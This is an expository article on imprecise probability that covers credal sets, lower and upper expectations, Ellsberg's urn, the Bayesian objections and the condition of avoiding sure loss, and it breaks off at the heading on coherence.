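# Imprecise Probability and Epistemic Irrelevance: Reasoning with Lower and Upper Expectations

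## A single prior, a set of priors, and deep uncertainty

Theories of imprecise probability represent beliefs by a set of probability distributions, or by the lower and upper bounds that such a set places on probabilities and expected values. Orthodox Bayesian theory, the most developed account of reasoning under uncertainty, uses a single distribution. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and engineers have used sets mainly when the evidence is too thin or too conflicting to single out one distribution. In imprecise probability, epistemic irrelevance is the judgement that learning one thing would not change one's bounds on another.

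### One distribution

A probability distribution $p$ on a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which is or will be the true one, gives each outcome $x$ a nonnegative number $p(x)$. These numbers add up to 1. An event is any collection of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outcomes. If each face of a die has probability 1/6, the event "even" has probability 1/2.

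A gamble is a reward whose size depends on which outcome is true. Formally it is a function $f$ that attaches a real number $f(x)$, possibly negative, to every outcome (where there are infinitely many outcomes, the rewards must also stay within some bound). The unit is utility on a linear scale, so that a tenth unit is worth exactly as much as the first. Money seldom behaves like that over large sums, which is why the theory does not count in dollars. The expectation of a gamble is the average of its rewards, each weighted by its probability:

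$$E_p(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

The probability of an event is the expectation of a gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

On the Bayesian account, a person who learns $B$ and nothing else should update by conditioning. If $B$ has positive probability, their new probability for $A$ should be the probability of $A$ given $B$, $P(A \mid B) = P(A \cap B)/P(B)$. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani considers someone who assigns probability 0.5 to a hypothesis, 0.2 to an experimental result, and 0.9 to the hypothesis given the result. The hypothesis and the result together then have probability 0.18. Bayes's rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The result has probability 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.04 if it is false, a ratio of nine, so the result raises the odds on the hypothesis from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. If the result had not occurred, the probability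 of the hypothesis would have fallen to 0.4.

In the orthodox picture, a person begins with one probability distribution, the prior, which covers everything they can have a view about. They update it only by conditioning on evidence, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) uses "strict Bayesian" for the view that rationality commits a person to exactly one probability function in any given deliberation. Imprecise probability starts by dropping that requirement.

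### A set of distributions

Suppose a coin looks slightly bent, and the evidence supports only that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Instead of picking a single value such as 0.5, one can keep the set of all distributions in that range. Levi calls such a set a credal set; philosophers also call it a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's belief state to that of a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they differ.

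Now take a gamble $f$ that pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails. Its expectation is $10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$, where $p$ is the probability of heads, and it varies across the set:

| Probability of heads | Expectation of $f$ | Expectation of $-f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −4 |

The lower expectation of a gamble is the smallest value its expectation takes over the credal set $\mathcal{M}$, and the upper expectation is the largest:

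$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(f).$$

Here they are 1 and 4. The last column of the table belongs to whoever stands on the other side of the bet, and the lowest figure in it is −4, which is minus the upper expectation of $f$. This holds in general, since the distribution that is kindest to $f$ is the harshest to $-f$. The relation is called conjugacy:

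$$\overline{E}(f) = -\underline{E}(-f).$$

By conjugacy, the lower expectations of all gambles determine the upper expectations. For events, the relation is $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. If the lower probability of tails is 0.4, for example, the upper probability of heads is 0.6.

At one extreme, the credal set contains a single distribution. Lower and upper expectations then coincide, the belief state is precise, and the theory reduces to the Bayesian one. At the other extreme is the vacuous state, whose credal set contains every distribution. For the coin, it would give $f$ a lower expectation of −5 and an upper expectation of 10. These are the gamble's worst and best payoffs, so they add nothing to its description. De Cooman and Zaffalon use a version of this state in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* for someone who knows only that the outcome lies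 in some group $B$. The credal set is then every distribution that gives $B$ probability 1, and the lower expectation of a gamble is its smallest payoff within $B$.

Authors usually take credal sets to be closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, so the minimum and maximum expectations exist. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Including these averages doesn't change the lower and upper expectations, because the expectation under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their expectations and so lies between them. In the coin example, the distributions with heads at 0.4 and at 0.6 would produce the same bounds on their own. These two are the extreme points of the set, the members that are not mixtures of other members. In practice, people compute lower expectations by checking only the extreme points.

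The lower envelope theorem establishes a one-to-one match between non-empty closed convex sets of distributions and lower expectations that meet the consistency conditions called coherence. One can therefore work with sets or with bounds, whichever is easier. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) traces this result to a theorem about separating convex sets with a plane. The bounds must cover gambles and not only events. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) constructs two different belief states that agree on the lower and upper probability of every event but disagree about the lower expectation of a gamble. This cannot happen with a single distribution, because its probabilities determine every expectation.

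Lower expectations can also be interpreted as prices. A person with the belief state above would buy the gamble at any price below 1 and sell it at any price above 4, but is not committed to doing either at prices in between. The literature calls lower expectations "lower previsions" when they are interpreted this way. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, and the results in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) hold under either.

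### Deep uncertainty

A coin is an easy example because everyone agrees on the possible outcomes and a few hundred tosses would narrow the range. Sets of distributions are more interesting in harder cases. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records, as an insurer does with house fires. With uncertainty, they cannot form such a group, generally because the situation is close to unique, as when a business decides whether to build for a market that does not yet exist.

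Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty gives imprecise probability less support than it seems to. In the same chapter, Knight says that the kind of uncertainty makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated case. The person turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and acts on it as on any other probability, which is nearly the Bayesian position. Knight observes that some probabilities rest on a record and some do not, but concluding that the second sort should not be single numbers is a further step.

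Policy analysts have a broader term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND Corporation, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another
- the probability distributions that represent uncertainty about the key variables in those models
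- the value to place on the possible outcomes.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, RAND's current page on the subject, has almost the same list. Deep uncertainty here includes disagreement, which Knight's definition does not mention, as well as ignorance.

Climate policy is the standard illustration. Analysts model the economy and the climate, assign distributions to quantities such as the sensitivity of temperature to greenhouse gases, often by asking experts, and average the results over all the futures the model generates. Lempert and colleagues grant that this has taught people useful things about early and delayed action, and that expected utility is the only consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. They doubt that the assumptions hold a century ahead, because nobody knows the likelihood of a radical invention or a political upheaval, and experts underestimate how often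 events will surprise them. Interested parties can also be expected to choose probabilities that favour the policy they already wanted. Lempert and colleagues instead run hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for strategies that do tolerably well across them, without using lower expectations.

A credal set can represent only part of deep uncertainty. It can represent uncertainty about which distribution is right, because it is a set of candidate distributions. It can also represent rival models, as long as each one yields a distribution over the same outcomes. It cannot represent disagreement about values, because a gamble's payoffs are already expressed in utilities. Levi deals with this by admitting a set of utility functions alongside the set of probabilities. Nor can a credal set represent an outcome that nobody thought to list. Even the vacuous state, which comes closest to total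 ignorance, represents only ignorance about which of the listed outcomes is true.

### Is there one correct distribution in the set?

People can mean different things by the same credal set. On the sensitivity-analysis reading, one distribution in the set is correct, and the others are included because nobody has been able to rule them out. De Cooman and Zaffalon call this the assumption of ideal precision. The person may lack the time or self-knowledge to find the correct distribution, so a conclusion is safe only if it holds for every distribution in the set. On the rival reading, the belief state itself is indeterminate, so there is no single correct distribution to find. The set describes that state completely, or as completely as anyone needs.

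Levi explains the difference with an image from the statistician I. J. Good, who pictured a person's probability judgements inside a black box. For a strict Bayesian, the box holds a single distribution, and a set of distributions is a list of guesses about which one it is. Levi thinks the box itself may hold many distributions, all permissible for calculating expected utilities. In his view, even a being with unlimited memory and perfect self-knowledge should sometimes decline to settle on a number, because the evidence does not warrant one.

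The difference affects which choices count as rational. Levi uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In one choice, a person can bet that a randomly drawn ball will be red or that it will be black, with a prize of $100 for being right. In a separate choice, the same prize is offered for "red or yellow" or for "black or yellow". Red has probability 1/3, and black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Suppose the person bets on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. No single distribution favours both bets, because red is more likely than black only if black's probability is below 1/3, and in that case "red or yellow" is also more likely than "black or yellow". So if one distribution is correct but unknown, the person has made a mistake somewhere. If many distributions are permissible,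 each bet is the better option in its choice under some of them. Expected utility then rules out none of the four bets, and Levi sees nothing irrational in the pair the person chose.

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to found the theory of probability as betting price, and the statistician Leonard Savage took the other side. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) reports their comparison with a triangle of which we know only the longest and shortest sides. We can only put bounds on its area, but that doesn't make the area itself indeterminate. Walley instead uses the example of Aristotle's lifetime. We can place it between 400 and 300 B.C. and could tighten those limits, but a lifetime would never shrink to a single point in time. Neither comparison proves anything, since each works only if a belief state is like the thing it is compared with.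 But they do clarify the disagreement, which is about whether the belief state itself is imprecise or only our knowledge of it.

Walley calls the sensitivity-analysis reading "both misleading and unnecessary". He considers it misleading because in most problems nobody can explain what the supposed correct distribution would be, and unnecessary because buying and selling prices already give the bounds a meaning. He accepts it in the exceptional cases where a precise but unknown distribution does exist. De Cooman and Zaffalon also reject ideal precision, but they point out that many of their results remain valid for someone who accepts it. A good deal of calculation can therefore be done without choosing between the two readings. The choice matters for judgements of independence, where the readings lead to different mathematical definitions, and epistemic irrelevance belongs with the indeterminate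 reading.

Levi uses "imprecise" only when a precise distribution exists but is hidden, and "indeterminate" when there is no precise distribution. Since the 1990s, though, the field has used "imprecise" for both cases.

### The line of descent

Doubts about numerical belief are much older than the theory. George Boole wrote in 1854 that it would be "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation, considered as an emotion, can be measured against a numerical standard. John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), arguing that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* leaves open whether Keynes would have welcomed sets of distributions, since he saw probability as a logical relation between propositions rather than a strength of belief. Bernard Koopman, in 1940, and later Good worked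 with upper and lower numerical values, which de Finetti regarded as a development of Keynes's idea. The theory of lower expectations adopts de Finetti's method, in which a probability is the price at which a person would take either side of a bet, and consistency means that no combination of bets is certain to lose. But de Finetti himself thought vagueness in probabilities was no different from measurement error in any applied science, and he saw little future in a separate theory of it.

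In 1961, Cedric Smith split de Finetti's single price into two, one for betting on an event and one for betting against it, with freedom to abstain in between. Peter Williams extended this to conditional bets and proved the envelope theorem in a 1975 technical report, which circulated until a journal published it in 2007. Levi had meanwhile arrived at convex sets of probabilities from philosophy, in a 1974 paper and then in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). In the book, he includes the averages of two conflicting opinions in the set because each average is a possible way of resolving the conflict. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which gave the field its name, developed the work of Keynes, de Finetti, Good, Smith, Williams and others into a general theory of statistical inference.

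## The case for sets of probabilities, and the Bayesian replies

Comparisons with triangles and lifetimes cannot settle whether a belief state may itself be imprecise. There are more direct arguments that it may, though their defenders disagree about how much these arguments prove. Mahtani distinguishes the view that rationality sometimes permits imprecise beliefs from the view that it sometimes requires them. A Bayesian who thinks every rational person has a single distribution has to reject both views, but one who only wants to keep using a single distribution can accept the first and reject the second.

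### Ellsberg's urn

Levi used Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, to separate two readings of a credal set, but economists know it mainly as evidence against expected utility. Suppose each bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The natural credal set contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between black and yellow. A bet on black has its lowest expected payoff if the urn has no black balls. A bet on "red or yellow" has its lowest expected payoff if all 60 are black, because then only the red balls can win.

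| Bet | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg predicted in 1961 that most people would strictly prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", again strictly. No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. Risk aversion can't remove the conflict, since with only two possible prizes, expected utility always favours the higher chance of the better one.

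A person who ranks bets by their lower expectations, as in the model the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, will have both of the preferences Ellsberg predicted, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. The credal set does not require ranking bets this way, and Levi's rule allows the two choices but does not require them.

Bayesians object that Ellsberg's preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets lose in the choice between red and black, and both win in the other choice. The two choices are otherwise identical, and a result that both options share should not affect which is better. Defenders of the preferences reply that yellow does make a difference, because adding it to black turns an unknown chance of winning into a known chance of 2/3, while adding it to red turns a known chance into an unknown one. Each side assumes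 its own answer to the disputed question of whether it matters to know one's chances.

Experiments can at least show how common the preferences are. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, gathered 40 studies of Ellsberg's urns. The share of people who avoided the unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion, ranged from 8% to 93% and averaged 56.6%. Some of them may have had no real preference, since anyone who gives each colour probability 1/3 is indifferent in both choices and might pick the known odds just to break the tie. In studies that tested for a strict preference, for instance by paying a larger prize on the ambiguous bet, the average was 51.2%.

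Other experiments have found less ambiguity aversion. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, varied the share of red cards in a deck to estimate the share at which each person was indifferent between the bets. Someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely is indifferent when red has probability 1/3, in both of Ellsberg's choices. To the experimenters' surprise, this prediction did substantially better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested the full set of axioms behind expected utility. People's choices were as consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown as when they were known, although unknown odds left more room for rival theories and individuals varied a great deal.

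### Is it a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, accept that many people choose as Ellsberg predicted but explain these choices as a misplaced habit. Outside the laboratory, someone offering a bet, like the seller of a used car, often knows more than the person taking it or can influence the odds. Avoiding unknown odds is sensible in such dealings, and people carry the habit into experiments where nobody is trying to beat them. If this is right, a Bayesian can explain the choices without a new theory of rational belief. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the people who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it.

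Direct tests of whether suspicion of the experimenter explains ambiguity aversion have given conflicting results. Oechssler and Roomets had students hammer nails into a board without knowing why, then used it to build a machine in which bouncing balls determined the mix of colours. Neither the students nor the experimenters could know the odds beforehand. About 40% of the students still avoided the ambiguous bet, roughly the same as in a version where someone could have rigged the urn. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, let other participants set the unknown odds by choosing between symbols such as a heart and a smiley. Across 16 sessions with 418 people, ambiguous bets were more popular than bets on a fair coin in 14 sessions. That part of the study did not reward people for their choice of bet, but Chen found the same tendency in a version that did. Chen also notes that people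 may have thought they could guess the more popular symbol, which would make the ambiguous bet better than even. Suspicion of the experimenter probably explains some ambiguity aversion, but the nailed-board result suggests it does not explain all of it.

Other results are hard to explain with credal sets as well as with single distributions. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) gave 27 people a choice of three bets. They could bet on drawing a white ball from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or they could bet on green or on yellow from a second urn, which held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Before betting, they would see two draws with replacement from the second urn, and they had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result. The most common plan was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two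 yellows, and on white after one of each.

A better plan is to respond to one of each colour by betting on whichever came first. Green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains, so the order of the draws picks the colour as a fair coin would. The bet therefore wins half the time, compared with 49% for a bet on white. Of the 27 people, 18 chose plans that some other plan beats in this way for every mix containing both colours. In a larger experiment with 708 Americans, *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) found that 55% preferred known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a better chance of winning.

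A person who picks the option with the best worst case would not choose like this, because the option they turned down was also better in the worst case. A person who rejects any option that another beats under every distribution in their set would not choose like this either. Many people apparently dislike unknown odds for their own sake, so the experiments are weak evidence that people's beliefs are credal sets.

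Ellsberg's remaining claim is that a thoughtful person may rationally keep the two preferences after seeing the contradiction. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a similar test, in which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains it to them. Chen mentions a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of people remained averse to ambiguity after hearing about the paradox, so the preferences pass the test when people consider them on their own. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply the test to the preferences' consequences over time. They argue that people with these preferences may avoid free information, or let money already spent affect a later choice, and would be embarrassed to find this out. Whether they are right depends on how people with credal sets should update and choose.

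If the preferences do survive, then rationality permits attitudes that no single distribution can represent. But the urn example gives no reason to think that rationality requires them, since someone who assigns 1/3 to each colour and is indifferent in both choices has made no obvious error.

### Indecision and indifference

Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize theories in which people always either prefer one of two options or are indifferent between them. They expressly exclude theories of incomplete preference, which provide a separate argument for credal sets.

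The case for sets of probabilities starts from the usual mathematical argument for a single distribution. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a representation theorem shows that the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under exactly one distribution. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosophers Mark Kaplan and James Joyce deny that rationality requires completeness. Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent, which involves judging the options equally good, from being undecided, which involves no such judgement.

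A small improvement to one option can distinguish someone with a set of probabilities from someone with a single probability. Compare a sure payment of 0.3 with a bet that pays 1 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is black. Suppose a person prefers an option only when its expectation is higher under every distribution in their set. The bet's expectation ranges from 0 to 2/3, so they have no preference. They still have none if the sure payment rises to 0.31, and would prefer the payment only if it exceeded 2/3. Someone whose probability for black is exactly 0.3 also has no preference at first, but prefers the sure payment once it rises to 0.31.

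One reply is that people must eventually choose, and that they at least weakly prefer whatever they choose. Joyce answers that behaviour reveals what a person wants only in some circumstances, and that nobody can tell which ones without knowing more about the person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that undecided and indifferent people behave differently when one option is slightly improved. This is right, but the difference appears only across several choices, because a single forced choice between the bet and 0.3 would look the same whether the person was undecided or indifferent.

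Without completeness, the theorem no longer produces a single distribution. But the gaps in a person's preferences can usually be filled in many ways that satisfy the remaining axioms, and each complete ordering has its own distribution. Kaplan proposes representing the person by the set of all these distributions. This credal set comes from the same theorem that Bayesians use, with one axiom removed. Each complete ordering also has its own utility function, so incomplete preferences may reflect unsettled values as well as unsettled beliefs.

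A Bayesian can grant that real people have gaps in their preferences and still treat completeness as an ideal to approach as closely as possible. Kaplan objects that this is the wrong ideal, because a person with complete preferences has a definite probability for every hypothesis and, where the evidence is poor, is "not giving evidence its due". Both sides therefore accept precision as an ideal for someone betting on a coin of known bias, but they disagree about whether a perfect reasoner with poor evidence would have precise probabilities.

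The distinction between indecision and indifference supports only the claim that people may leave gaps. Kaplan's claim that they are sometimes obliged to do so rests on a further view about what evidence can justify. Even permitting gaps has a drawback, because the theory will sometimes fail to recommend an action. Bradley accepts this in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, suggesting that under severe uncertainty, perhaps rationality can only rule out some options.

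### The weight of the evidence

Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but in either case it increases what he called the weight of the argument. Joyce contrasts weight, the amount of evidence, with balance, which is how far the evidence favours one side over the other. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, whose bias is unknown, has never been tossed. The evidence about each coin is balanced, but the evidence about the first has far more weight.

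The argument for credal sets is that a rational belief state should reflect this difference, and that the Bayesian's does not, because it assigns both coins a probability of 1/2 for heads. With credal sets, one can keep a probability of 1/2 for the tested coin and use the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon holds that belief should match evidence in character, so that sharp evidence warrants a sharp attitude and fuzzy evidence a fuzzy one. Joyce, quoted in Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, similarly calls imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

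Bayesians reply that the difference is in the person's other probabilities. Suppose that before seeing any tosses, a person considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. For the untested coin, a single head raises their probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. If the tested coin has landed heads exactly 50 times in 100, one more head raises it only from 1/2 to 52/103, or about 0.505. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this kind of stability resilience. A single distribution can therefore represent weight through the probabilities the person would have after learning more.

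The same difference appears in second-order probabilities, which are probabilities of the possible chances. In this example, the person's distribution over the chance of heads has a mean of 1/2 for both coins, but its standard deviation is about 0.29 for the untested coin and 0.05 for the tested one. So Bayesians can tell the two states of evidence apart.

A further argument is that resilience has no effect on a single bet. Both coins give a bet on heads the same expected utility, so an orthodox Bayesian has no reason to prefer the tested one. If that preference is rational, the orthodox account is still incomplete, and adding a rule that rewarded resilience directly would depart from orthodoxy as much as credal sets do. But this is Ellsberg's problem again, and a Bayesian who thinks the Ellsberg preferences are a mistake will say the same about preferring the tested coin.

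The other way is to ask where the second-order distribution comes from. A person might think that the untested coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. They would also start by giving heads a probability of 1/2, but after seeing one head they would be certain that every later toss will land heads. The evidence does not favour the even spread of chances over this distribution or many others. The original complaint, that the evidence does not justify one exact distribution, therefore applies to the second-order distribution too.

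Credal sets distinguish the two coins, but nobody has shown that any feature of a credal set measures the weight of evidence in general. Walley tentatively suggests something like using the width of the interval for heads, with a narrower interval meaning more evidence. But suppose two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which side the coin favours. There is now more evidence, and a wide interval still seems right. An observation can even widen the interval whatever its outcome, which is called dilation.

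Another Bayesian reply, which Schoenfield made in 2012, is that the evidence always supports a precise degree of belief, but people with limited powers of calculation need not have one. On this view, imprecision would never be appropriate for a perfect reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that her argument shows only that some imprecision comes from the difficulty of assessing complicated evidence. With the untested coin there is hardly anything to calculate, so a faster reasoner would be no better able to name its bias.

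### How much imprecision would evidence require?

The view that imprecision is sometimes required comes mainly from the argument from weight. Joyce holds that beliefs should be no sharper than the evidence requires. Mahtani's example is whether it will snow in London on a particular New Year's Day several years ahead. On Joyce's view, a degree of belief of exactly 0.35 would be irrational because there is so little relevant evidence.

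A duty of this kind needs a rule for how imprecise to be. Roger White formulated one, the chance grounding thesis, without endorsing it. It requires a person's range of probabilities to cover every chance the evidence leaves open. If all they know about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, their credal set must include every value between those limits and none outside. Joyce thinks this is too strict. Suppose they also know that someone picked the coin at random from a bag in which every coin with chance $v$ of heads has a partner with chance $1 - v$. The evidence still leaves open the same chances, but each pair averages 1/2, so Joyce allows a precise probability of 1/2. He requires the full range only when the interval is all the evidence the person has.

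Those who think imprecision is permissible but not required can place weaker demands on belief. They may accept the principal principle, under which a person who knows the chance of an event should have a degree of belief equal to it. For the coin with a chance between 0.2 and 0.8, a person must then stay within that range but need not use the whole range. They may assign a single probability of 0.5, or even 0.7.

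The stricter view also has to explain how evidence can justify exact limits. If the evidence about snow cannot justify 0.35 over 0.36, how can it justify a range from 0.1 to 0.4 over one from 0.11 to 0.41? Walley partly answers this by regarding most credal sets as incomplete descriptions. The limits then record only the bets a person is definitely willing to make, and wider limits are merely more cautious. This is convincing if the aim is to avoid claiming too much. It helps less if someone says that the evidence requires one particular set, because they still have to say which one.

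### Suspending judgement

A person with no evidence either way may want to take neither side of a bet, which is difficult with a single distribution. If the expected value of one side is $e$, the expected value of the other is $-e$. At least one of these is zero or more, so at least one side is always acceptable. With a credal set, both sides can have a negative lower expectation, so the person can decline both.

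Bayesians reply that one can suspend judgement about heads by giving it probability 1/2. This is an instance of the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason: if there is no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, give them equal probabilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes and the philosopher Jon Williamson defend a more general method based on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

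$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

The method is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, the evidence fixes the probability of red at 1/3. Splitting the rest equally between black and yellow gives an entropy of about 1.10, while assigning 1/6 to black and 1/2 to yellow gives 1.01. The equal split has the highest entropy possible, and it is the distribution that leaves a person indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices.

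*Symmetry of Models Versus Models of Symmetry* (de Cooman and Miranda, 2008) argues that the principle confuses ignorance with knowledge. Suppose one gamble wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. A person who knows that the coin is symmetrical is indifferent between the gambles and would swap one for the other if paid one cent. A person who knows nothing about the coin has no reason to prefer either gamble, but also no reason to call them equal. Swapping could leave them two euros worse off, so a person with the vacuous credal set would need a payment of two euros to be sure of not losing by the swap.

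A Bayesian who treats heads and tails alike must give each probability 1/2, and so must act like someone who knows that the coin is symmetrical. A credal set can treat them alike without requiring equal probabilities. For example, the set with the probability of heads anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 is unchanged if the two labels are swapped, although most of its members favour one side. De Cooman and Miranda call this weak invariance and use it to represent symmetrical beliefs. To represent a belief that the coin itself is symmetrical, they use strong invariance, which requires every member of the set to be unchanged by the swap and so leaves only the distribution with heads at 1/2. Keynes also suggested using the principle of indifference only where there is a positive reason to treat the possibilities alike.

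The principle also runs into difficulty when the possibilities can be described in more than one way. Jake Chandler sets out two conditions on suspending judgement about a quantity $X$. Ranges of $X$ of equal length should be treated alike, and anyone who suspends judgement about $X$ should also suspend it about $1/X$, which carries the same information. Suppose $X$ lies between 1 and 2. Under a uniform distribution on $X$, the probability that $X$ is below 1.5 is 1/2. But $1/X$ lies between 1/2 and 1, and $X$ is below 1.5 exactly when $1/X$ is above 2/3. Under a uniform distribution on $1/X$, the probability of that event is 2/3, so no single distribution meets both conditions. Climate scientists face this problem because the time that ice remains in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls.

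In a less scientific example from Elga, a stranger takes a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be another tube of toothpaste? If the possibilities are "toothpaste" and "something else", the principle of indifference gives 1/2. If they are "toothpaste", "jellyfish" and "something else", it gives 1/3. Maximum entropy gives the same answers, because it also depends on how the possibilities are listed.

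Williamson replies that the choice of language is a kind of evidence, since people develop words for distinctions that have proved useful. This may help with the cloud example, if physicists have good reason to treat one of the two quantities as basic. It seems not to help with the bag example, because people didn't develop words like "toothpaste" and "jellyfish" to predict what strangers carry around.

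The vacuous credal set avoids the problem because it contains every distribution, however one describes the outcomes. For $X$ between 1 and 2, it gives every smaller range a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, and it does the same for $1/X$. But someone who adopts this set has no view about any of these ranges, and under the standard rule for updating a credal set, they would not learn from later observations which outcomes to expect. A smaller set would be more useful, but someone would have to choose it, and that choice could again depend on how the outcomes are described.

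A Bayesian can also deny that anyone needs to suspend judgement. William James argued that people are free to believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence, and de Finetti's view of probability is close to this. On that view, 1/2 and 1/3 are both acceptable for the toothpaste, and it is harmless that different descriptions lead to different numbers. This reply weakens the case that people must decline to name a number, which would need an argument that every number is wrong. It does not show that declining is irrational, so people may still be permitted to do so. Elga, who invented the example, thinks that a rational person must still have a precise number for the toothpaste, because of what people without one may do when they are offered a pair of bets.

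## Lower and upper expectations and what makes them coherent

In his argument, Elga describes a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept, as is common in this debate. De Finetti's betting price, or fair price, makes this idea exact for single distributions. It is the price at which the person would trade when an opponent chooses their side of the bet and the quantity. In an example from Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, a person with a probability of 0.7 for some event must be equally ready to pay 70 cents for a contract worth 1 euro if the event happens and to sell that contract for 70 cents.

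The theory of lower expectations separates the highest buying price, which is the lower expectation, from the lowest selling price, which is the upper expectation. Someone might buy Wheeler's contract for anything up to 30 cents and sell it for anything from 70 cents. At prices in between they are still free to trade, and would be right to if the only alternative on offer were certain to pay less. If $f - \mu$ is the result of paying $\mu$ for the gamble $f$, the two prices are

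$$\underline{E}(f) = \sup\{\mu : f - \mu \text{ is acceptable}\}, \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \inf\{\mu : \mu - f \text{ is acceptable}\}.$$

The supremum is the limit that acceptable buying prices approach. As Miranda points out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, the person may or may not be willing to buy at exactly that price.

De Finetti's account differs in one assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, he assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a gamble at some price must be happy to sell it at that price.

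### Avoiding sure loss

Some lists of prices are plainly mistaken. Suppose a person would pay up to 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if $A$ happens, and up to 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if it does not. Together the bets cost 1.1 and exactly one pays, so the person is certain to lose 0.1. Lowering each price by 0.01 would still leave a loss of 0.08. Buying the bet against $A$ for 0.5 has the same effect as selling the bet on $A$ for 0.5, so this person is willing to buy the bet on $A$ for 0.6 and sell it back for 0.5.

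A list of prices avoids sure loss if no combination of purchases has this result. For any gambles $f_1, \dots, f_n$ on the list and any nonnegative quantities $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, there must be an outcome in which the purchases together at least break even:

$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,[f_i(x) - \underline{E}(f_i)] \ge 0.$$

(With infinitely many outcomes, a supremum replaces the maximum.) The condition assumes that people who accept several bets separately should also accept them together, in any quantities.

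Avoiding sure loss is a weak requirement. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, note that it even allows a buying price below a gamble's smallest payoff. Someone who would pay at most 0.5 for a gamble that always pays at least 1 will never lose money on it, but they turn down a guaranteed profit if it is offered at a price between 0.5 and 1.

### Coherence

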